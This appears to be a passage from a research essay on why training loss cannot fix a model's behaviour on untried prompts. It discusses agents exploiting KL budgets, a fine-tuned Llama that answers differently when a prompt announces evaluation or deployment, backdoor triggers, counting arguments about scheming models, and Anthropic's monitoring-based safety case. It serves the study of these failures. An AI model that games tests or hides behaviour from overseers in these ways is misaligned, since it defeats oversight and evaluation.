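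A budget of 10 nats lets an agent always do something that the base model does in one of every e¹⁰ (about 22,000) conversations. Cohen and colleagues consider it implausible that real teachers stay silent even that often, but they did not measure how often teachers do. The experiment supports the claim that agents can use a small budget to exploit simple behaviour that an imitator fails to rule out. It does not test the theorem, which concerns an uncomputable imitator and unprecedented events.

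Commenters on the forum post *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* questioned how specific this problem is to imitation. One argued that if a reward generalizes reliably to a new situation, normal behaviour probably does too. Another replied that rewards generalize further, since people can recognize a cure for malaria even if they can't predict the steps that lead to it. A third compared the silent teacher to adversarial examples, which are images changed slightly to fool a classifier, and suggested applying the penalty to summaries of a text as well as to its tokens. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) instead fine-tunes the reward model so that it does not overrate unfamiliar responses. With this reward, training worked better without a KL penalty than with one.

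### Asking for help on unfamiliar prompts

Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that asks for help when plausible models of the trusted people disagree. It ranks the models by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and those above it. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any remaining model assigns to it. These probabilities may add up to less than one, and the shortfall is the probability that the imitator asks for help.

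With α = 0.05, both the balancing model and the stopping model remain in the set. Both predict the end token with certainty after "ab", so the imitator never queries there, but after "aba" each assigns probability zero to the token the other predicts, so the imitator always queries. With α = 0.2, the stopping model's weight of 1/9 is too small for it to stay in the set, and the imitator adds b after "aba" without querying.

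The safety guarantee therefore needs a small α. If α is below δ times the true model's initial weight, the true model stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − δ. The imitator then never gives an action more probability than the trusted people do, so an agent within a KL divergence limit of the imitator is within the same limit of the people. Each answer also becomes new data for the situation that led to the query. Cohen and colleagues cite a proof that the probability of a query tends to zero over time.

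Nobody can compute this imitator either. An ensemble of networks could stand in for the set of plausible models, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on one where mistakes could be catastrophic, unless there is a strong argument that it covers all the important possibilities. Networks with the same bias can all give the same wrong answer, as in the year 2100 example, and then nothing triggers a request for help.

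Researchers have developed cheaper measures of unfamiliarity, mostly for reward models. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) reviews several, including ensembles that share most of their network and Bayesian last layers, which calculate a variance for each predicted reward. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) builds on random network distillation, in which one network learns to copy the outputs of a fixed random network on familiar inputs. A large copying error then indicates an unfamiliar input. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) uses a distance in the model's internal features:

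u = √( hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h )

where h is the feature vector of an input and Σ describes how much each feature varies in the fine-tuning data. A value of 2 in a feature with variance 4 gives u = 1, while a value of 1 in a feature with variance 0.01 gives u = 10. These methods look for unfamiliar responses, but the same calculations could be applied to prompts. They would miss a new prompt whose features look ordinary because the network ignores what is new about it.

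A language model also provides its own measure, the probability it gives to the prompt. The loss constrains this probability, unlike the completion. A perfect model gives every impossible prompt a prefix probability of zero, and if KL(p||q) is at most ε, all the texts that the source never produces have a total probability of at most 1 − e^(−ε) under the model. But ordinary long prompts are very improbable too. At three nats per token, a 100-token prompt has a probability of e⁻³⁰⁰. Developers would have to compare a prompt with others of similar length and kind, and any threshold would flag some harmless typing errors and miss some impossible prompts with only one odd token.

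If developers train a model to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar prompts, the loss still leaves open its response to a new kind of unfamiliar prompt. A separate program that measures unfamiliarity and blocks answers avoids this problem because its rule applies to every prompt. Wherever it blocks an answer, it removes the freedom, but it does so by replacing the completion with a refusal or a request for help. A full-support mixture removes the freedom only for a model that reaches the exact minimum of the loss. Selected data, on-policy training and KL penalties change which prompts the loss leaves open, and the completions of those prompts still depend on inductive bias.

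## What follows for safety properties that show only on untried prompts?

Developers often want to make safety claims about every prompt, such as that a model never explains how to make nerve gas or that it behaves the same when nobody is watching. A low loss cannot establish such a claim, because two models with the same loss can differ on zero-probability prompts. Testers can type in some of these prompts and read the completions, but they cannot try every prompt the claim covers.

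No number of refusals can prove that a model never explains how to make nerve gas, though one harmful answer would disprove it. It is even harder to test whether a model behaves the same when it is unobserved, because every prompt a tester sends is observed. Testers can only imitate unobserved use, and the imitation may not be good enough.

### What a clean test can show

Suppose a tester draws 10,000 prompts at random from some distribution T and the model never fails. If its failure rate under T is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^10,000. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

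p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10,000) ≈ 0.0003

So the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate under T is at most about 0.03 per cent. If the rate were higher, more than 95 in 100 such tests would have found at least one failure. For n clean trials the bound is roughly 3/n, so a bound of one in a million requires about three million clean trials. The calculation assumes that the draws are independent and the tester recognizes every failure. A rate of 0.03 per cent would still mean 300,000 failures in a billion prompts.

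Users' prompts follow their own distribution D, and the bound carries over only as far as D resembles T. If no prompt is more than r times as likely under D as under T, the failure rate under D is at most r times the rate under T. With r = 10, the bound is 0.3 per cent. A single prompt that is possible under D but impossible under T makes r infinite. If 1 per cent of users' prompts are of a kind the test never includes and the rest follow T, the model may fail on all of that 1 per cent, and the bound rises to 1.03 per cent. The test gives no bound for an attacker who sends only prompts of that kind.

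Testers can also search for failures instead of sampling prompts at random. Searching usually finds more failures, but if it finds none, testers can't use that result to estimate a failure rate, because the prompts they tried are not a random sample from any distribution.

### Several objectives that fit the same training

Some safety researchers describe what a model learns as an objective. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Evan Hubinger distinguishes the loss function developers train a model on from the objective the model may learn to follow internally. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Hubinger and colleagues, discusses the gap between the two and uses the word "unidentifiability" for cases where the training environment contains too little information to single out the intended objective.

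A commenter on the essay *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) describes a simple case from a video game. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. Going right earned the same reward as collecting the coin in every training level, and the agent learned to go right. When the researchers put the coin in random places in just a couple of per cent of the training levels, the agent learned to collect it.

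Training gave no weight to levels with the coin elsewhere, so the reward did not determine the agent's behaviour there, just as the training loss did not determine the completion of "aba". Saying that the agent has an objective adds the assumption that its behaviour in all these levels follows from one short description. If that is right, testing a few well-chosen levels can show how the agent will behave in many others, as it did here. It also means that a wrong objective can produce skilful, consistent failures, which is why safety researchers worry about it more than about random errors.

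### Models that can recognize a test

In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) asks when behavioural tests can verify that a model is aligned, meaning that it behaves as its developers intend in every situation. The model's policy π(a | h, z) is the probability that it takes action a given the interaction history h and a signal z that correlates with being tested. The signal might be a safety notice in the system prompt or the typical formatting of a benchmark question.

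The theorem has three assumptions:

- Testers observe the model on a finite set of histories.
- The model's policy can depend on z.
- Two policies exist that agree on all the tested histories but differ on others.

So no test restricted to those histories can distinguish the two policies. This can be proved by multiplying the action probabilities along each history, as in the chain rule for texts. Every factor is the same under both policies, so the products are too.

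This adds very little to the fact that finite testing is incomplete. The third assumption already contains the disagreement that the theorem is about, and the signal is unnecessary to the proof because the two policies agree during the test whatever z is. Santos-Grueiro calls the theorem illustrative, not a universal impossibility result.

More tests may gradually close an ordinary gap in coverage, but if a model reacts to a signal that all the tests share, more tests of the same kind will never reveal its other behaviour. Santos-Grueiro simulates agents that cross a grid with deadly lava. Every test layout has guardrails, but only half of the layouts in use do. One agent avoids the lava with or without guardrails, and the other takes a risky shortcut when there are none. In 100,000 test episodes each, the first agent failed 0.009 per cent of the time and the second 0.008 per cent. In use,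 the first failed 0.024 per cent of the time and the second 48.4 per cent.

Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how far behaviour can differ between tests and use. Let R record whether the model is in a test or in use, with equal prior probability, and let Z be everything the model observes. The mutual information I(Z; R) measures how much Z reveals about R. If V is the largest difference in the probability of any set of actions between tests and use, then

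V ≤ √( 2 · I(Z; R) )

with the information in nats. If tests look exactly like use, the information is zero and average behaviour has to be the same. At 0.005 nats, no probability can differ by more than ten percentage points. This gives testers something to aim for, but it is again an average. If one real prompt in a million contains a phrase that no test includes, Z reveals almost nothing about R overall, and the model can still behave completely differently whenever the phrase appears. Anyone who trains a model to misbehave only after a secret trigger, known as a backdoor, can rely on this.

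To show that real language models can have such policies, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on about 1,500 examples. The model learned to print the label "refuse" when the system prompt announced an evaluation and "comply" when it announced deployment. With exactly those system prompts, it chose the right label for every new user prompt. Rewording the system prompts gave very different results:

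| Reworded system prompt | "Refuse" | "Comply" | Neither label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announces an evaluation | 458 | 0 | 982 |
| Announces deployment | 501 | 1 | 938 |

A tester who simulated deployment with slightly different wording would have seen the second behaviour once in 1,440 attempts. The model had learned to react more to the wording of the announcement than to its meaning.

Santos-Grueiro produced the switch with a little ordinary fine-tuning, which shows that such a model is easy to make on purpose. But the training data contained both announcements with different labels, so the loss required the model to switch. The experiment can't show how often training on one kind of prompt alone would produce a model that behaves differently on the other. The paper's conclusion that inductive bias does not restore identifiability in practice is therefore too strong.

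### What behaviour can rule out

If we assume enough about an agent, its behaviour in one environment limits what it will do in another. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that the agent always chooses the decision with the highest expected utility according to its own model of the world, and that this model is correct about the effects of the agent's decisions in the training environment. Observers see the agent's decisions, the circumstances and the resulting utility, but not the world model.

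Suppose that a medical system recommends treatment A or B, and that utility is 1 if the treatment works and 0 if it fails. High blood pressure occurs in a share s of the training cases. Among these patients, A works 80 per cent of the time and B 20 per cent. What will the system recommend if another drug gives every patient high blood pressure? The training data do not show how the treatments would work for patients whose pressure would otherwise have been normal. For them, the system's world model could contain any success rate from 0 to 1. Its expected utilities therefore satisfy

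A: at least 0.8 s

B: at most 0.2 s + (1 − s)

If s is 0.9, A's expected utility is at least 0.72 and B's is at most 0.28, so the system will not recommend B. If s is 0.3, these bounds are 0.24 and 0.76, and two systems that behaved identically in training may recommend different treatments. The threshold between these cases is s = 0.625. Bellot and colleagues prove that whenever the condition fails, some world model that fits the data makes the other decision optimal.

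The share s has the same role here as the prefix probability in the training loss. The rarer a circumstance was in training, the less the data constrain what the agent does when somebody imposes it, and at s = 0 the data do not constrain that behavior at all. Observing the agent in several environments tightens the limits on what it might do. But if the agent learns only that something has changed, and not how, Bellot and colleagues prove that no decision can be ruled out, whatever the training data were. Some information about the new environment, such as how common each circumstance is there, can make the agent partly predictable again.

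These results assume that every combination of circumstances and decisions has positive probability in the data. They therefore cover rearrangements of familiar circumstances, but not prompts unlike anything in training. They also assume that observers can see the utility that the agent maximizes. If the agent instead maximizes a proxy whose relation to that utility is unknown, the limits disappear. If observers know something about the relation, weaker limits remain. In a medical example from the paper, the agent's preference for one treatment over the other, on a scale from −1 to 1, is at least −0.4 if observers know its utility. If they know only that the proxy agrees with at least 90 per cent of the successes they observe, the lower limit is −0.64.

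These predictions are only as reliable as the restrictions they depend on, and a language model might not maximize any fixed utility. The same limit applied to the smaller classes of models discussed earlier.

### Does a large number of bad options make one likely?

If many objectives fit the training data and only a few are intended, training may seem likely to produce an unintended one. The best-known argument of this kind is about scheming, in which a model behaves well during training in order to gain power later. Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) describes a strict version of the argument. A schemer can score well in training with almost any long-term goal, because behaving well for now serves nearly all of them, while a non-schemer needs a fairly specific goal. So more of the models that score well are schemers than non-schemers, and other things being equal, training should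 select a schemer. Carlsmith finds a looser version more convincing, in which there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight.

Belrose and Pope object that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never generalize. A network that generalizes has to compute a specific function on new inputs, while one that memorizes its training data can do anything on them. In their example, a network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. It added new numbers correctly, even though about 10^430,096,561 functions fit those problems and almost all of them get nearly every other sum wrong.

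Belrose and Pope cite an experiment showing that networks can represent the bad functions. Researchers rewarded an image classifier for doing badly on held-out data, and found solutions with almost perfect training accuracy but less than 53 per cent accuracy on new images, where guessing gives 50. Ordinary training from the same setup reached 98.5 per cent. The bad solutions were close to the good one in weight space, but ordinary training did not reach them.

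Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, the rule that one should give every outcome equal probability unless there is a reason to favour some. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates the problem with Joseph Bertrand's puzzle about how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. The probability is 1/3 if one picks the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks a random point along a radius and draws the chord through it perpendicular to the radius, and 1/4 if one picks the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. "Random" has no definite meaning until one specifies how the chord is drawn, and a count of possible goals likewise depends on how one lists them.

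Defenders of counting arguments reply that Belrose and Pope's parody counts functions, whereas training searches over settings of a network's weights, and many settings can compute the same function. Suppose that programs stand in for weight settings and that every program has 20 bits. A general rule that fits the training data needs 5 bits and leaves 15 free, so 2¹⁵ = 32,768 programs implement it. Memorizing the training data takes 12 bits and leaves 8 for the answers to new inputs, which makes 256 programs. The memorizing programs may compute as many as 256 different functions, while the others all compute the same one, but a program chosen at random from those that fit is still 128 times as likely to follow the rule as to memorize, so by this count networks should generalize.

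The corrected count is a simplicity argument, since simple rules leave more bits free. One commenter under the essay applies it to scheming, arguing that a program that pursues some unspecified long-term goal has more free bits than one that has to specify helpfulness. The commenter adds that a schemer would answer ordinary test questions correctly, so neural networks' success on them is no evidence against scheming. Another commenter asks what counting still adds once each option has a weight. After 600 heads in 1,000 tosses of a biased coin, nearly all possible values for the probability of heads are wrong, but one can be confident that the true value is close to 0.6.

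Researchers disagree about these weights. Carlsmith complains that discussions of simplicity often leave unclear what simplicity means, or in what sense training selects for it. Hubinger measures it by the length of the code needed to write down an algorithm. Scheming also takes extra computation, because the model has to track both the truth and its cover story, so a bias towards fast computation would make scheming less likely. Belrose and Pope point out that networks have a known bias towards functions that change little when the input changes, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour abruptly when it detects an opportunity. They put the probability that scheming will emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less.

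The non-identifiability proof shows that perfect models with and without a property exist, but not how likely training is to reach them, so it does not support either side. In the aⁿbⁿ experiment, for example, the Transformer was able to fail on every impossible prompt, but every ordinary run failed on some and succeeded on others.

The argument from generalization has limits too. The new sums and images in Belrose and Pope's examples came from the same distribution as the training data, so the loss on fresh data would have penalized mistakes on them. Good results on such data show that training has a useful bias, but not that the bias extends to prompts the distribution excludes. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* takes a middle position that seems right to us. It argues that a count gives some evidence when nothing else is known, but less evidence the further the count is from the process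 that produces the model. In a comment, its author points out that hardly any of the possible DNA sequences for an animal as clever as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution repeatedly produces legs.

Researchers could estimate the probability directly by training many models and counting how often each behaviour appears. This is possible for behaviour that a tester can observe, such as refusing unusual prompts, and the rate of refusal differs between training runs. It is much harder for scheming, because a schemer that recognized the test would pass it.

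### Looking inside the network

Although training loss leaves open how a model will respond to zero-probability prompts, a trained network has definite weights, which determine its next-token distribution after every prompt, tried or not. The network therefore contains the information needed to predict its behavior on untried prompts, but the difficulty is extracting it without running them all. Santos-Grueiro recommends that testers record a model's internal activations as well as its answers, since two models could give the same answers through different computations.

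*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, the source of the earlier experiment on English questions, tests whether this can work. Its main experiment uses 270 small Transformers that classify strings of parentheses as valid or invalid. In the training data, every valid string has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and is properly nested, and every invalid string has neither property. A network can therefore fit the training data with either an equal-count rule or a nesting rule. All 270 reached at least 99 per cent accuracy on new strings of the same kind.

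The researchers then tested the networks on 1,000 strings that the training data excluded, such as "())(", with equal numbers of both symbols but wrong nesting. The equal-count rule accepts these strings, and the nesting rule rejects them. Of the 270 networks, 66 accepted every string, 28 rejected at least 90 per cent, and most of the others fell in between. Another 18, all with a single layer and no weight decay, accepted a string if it began with an opening parenthesis and rejected it otherwise. That rule would misclassify many familiar strings, so these networks must have used something else on those, and no test on familiar strings would have revealed the opening-parenthesis rule.

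Attention patterns on familiar strings partly predicted these results. The researchers examined attention heads, the parts of a Transformer that give each earlier token a weight and so determine how much it contributes to the next layer. They looked for heads whose weights separated closing parentheses that nothing had opened, such as the third symbol in "())(", from other positions in at least 80 per cent of the familiar strings that contained both. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96 per cent of those with such a head rejected most of the excluded strings. The absence of such a head was less informative, because 32 per cent of the networks that rejected most of the excluded strings had none.

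They also tested predictions on held-out networks. The table gives the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen network that follows the hierarchical rule above a randomly chosen one that does not. The hierarchical rule is nesting for parentheses and moving the main clause's auxiliary for English questions. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Predictor | Parentheses: new networks | Parentheses: new training settings | English questions: new networks |
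|---|---|---|---|
| Presence of the attention head | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Depth, width and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 | not applicable |

Knowing the training settings was more useful than looking inside the network when the researchers had already seen those settings. The settings were almost useless for new combinations of depth and weight decay, but the attention patterns still helped. The 79 autoregressive models for English questions all had the same settings. Among them, the informative sign was a head that attended to the main clause's auxiliary just before the model wrote the question, and 59 of the models had one.

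In the parenthesis networks, some heads that predicted the nesting rule worked against it. The researchers flattened the attention weights so that every earlier token counted equally. Networks with heads that had favoured the wrongly closed positions in the excluded strings then rejected fewer of those strings. Networks with heads that had favoured the remaining positions rejected more, even though those heads were just as good a sign of the nesting rule. In the 79 language models, removing the heads changed the results by less than one percentage point, so this opposing effect did not appear there.

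Flattening the weights lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 per cent on average, and its effects on familiar and excluded strings were weakly correlated. A quarter of the heads of one type attended to different positions on excluded strings than on familiar ones. A correct explanation of how a network handles familiar inputs may therefore not describe how it handles other inputs.

The method has worked only under favourable conditions. The researchers could train hundreds of networks, knew both candidate rules in advance and could check every prediction. A developer of a large model has a few training runs at most and no list of the rules the model might follow on an unfamiliar request. The researchers add that individual attention heads matter less in larger models.

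These measurements are also limited in principle because they all come from familiar inputs. A network could contain a unit that stays at zero on every familiar input but changes the answer on some others. On familiar inputs, the network's other activations would be the same without that unit. Attention patterns predict behaviour on new strings because training tends to produce certain patterns together with certain rules, so this prediction also relies on inductive bias. Reading the weights directly would avoid this problem, but nobody can yet do that for a large model in enough detail to predict its completions.

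### Assurance for a model in use

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows how a developer argues for safety without being able to test every prompt. It claims that unknown severe misalignment that pervades a model's behaviour is very unlikely. For misalignment that depends on the context, it claims only that the expected harm is low. This difference is to be expected, since a fault that shows in most contexts should turn up in testing, while one that needs a particular context may not.

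The argument then relies partly on safeguards, such as monitoring what models do inside the company and running them in restricted environments. Their advantage over tests is that they act on the prompts a model actually receives. Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognize evaluations more often than it believes, and that some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

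The evaluation group METR reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agree as a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. They base this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on the safeguards and alignment training. They consider the report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they doubt that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly light and based only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions.

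An argument from limited capabilities doesn't require knowing what a model would do on untried prompts, because a model that is unable to cause a catastrophe won't cause one on any prompt. But the argument gets weaker as models become more capable. It also depends on tests, and a model might show an ability only on prompts that the testers did not try. Anthropic lists this as a limitation, noting that its models might have stronger hidden capabilities than it believes.
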